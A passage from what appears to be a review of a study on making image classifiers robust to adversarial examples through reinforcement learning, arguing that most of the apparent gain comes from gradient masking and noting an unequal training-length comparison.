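| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% | 30.88% |

Reinforcement learning without adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 51 points, but the gain nearly disappeared under APGD and Square Attack. Adversarial examples from another network were also far more effective than a direct PGD attack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples but does not remove them.

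They found that successive PGD gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 in the supervised network and −0.2 in the other. A negative cosine means consecutive steps partly undo each other. APGD shortens its steps when it stops making progress, which plausibly explains why it succeeds where fixed-step PGD fails.

The combination with adversarial training is more promising, because its advantage persists under APGD, Square Attack and transferred examples. However, the comparison is unequal, because the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100. Training supervised networks for longer, with the same reduced weight on hard images, would show whether the random rewards contribute to the remaining gain.
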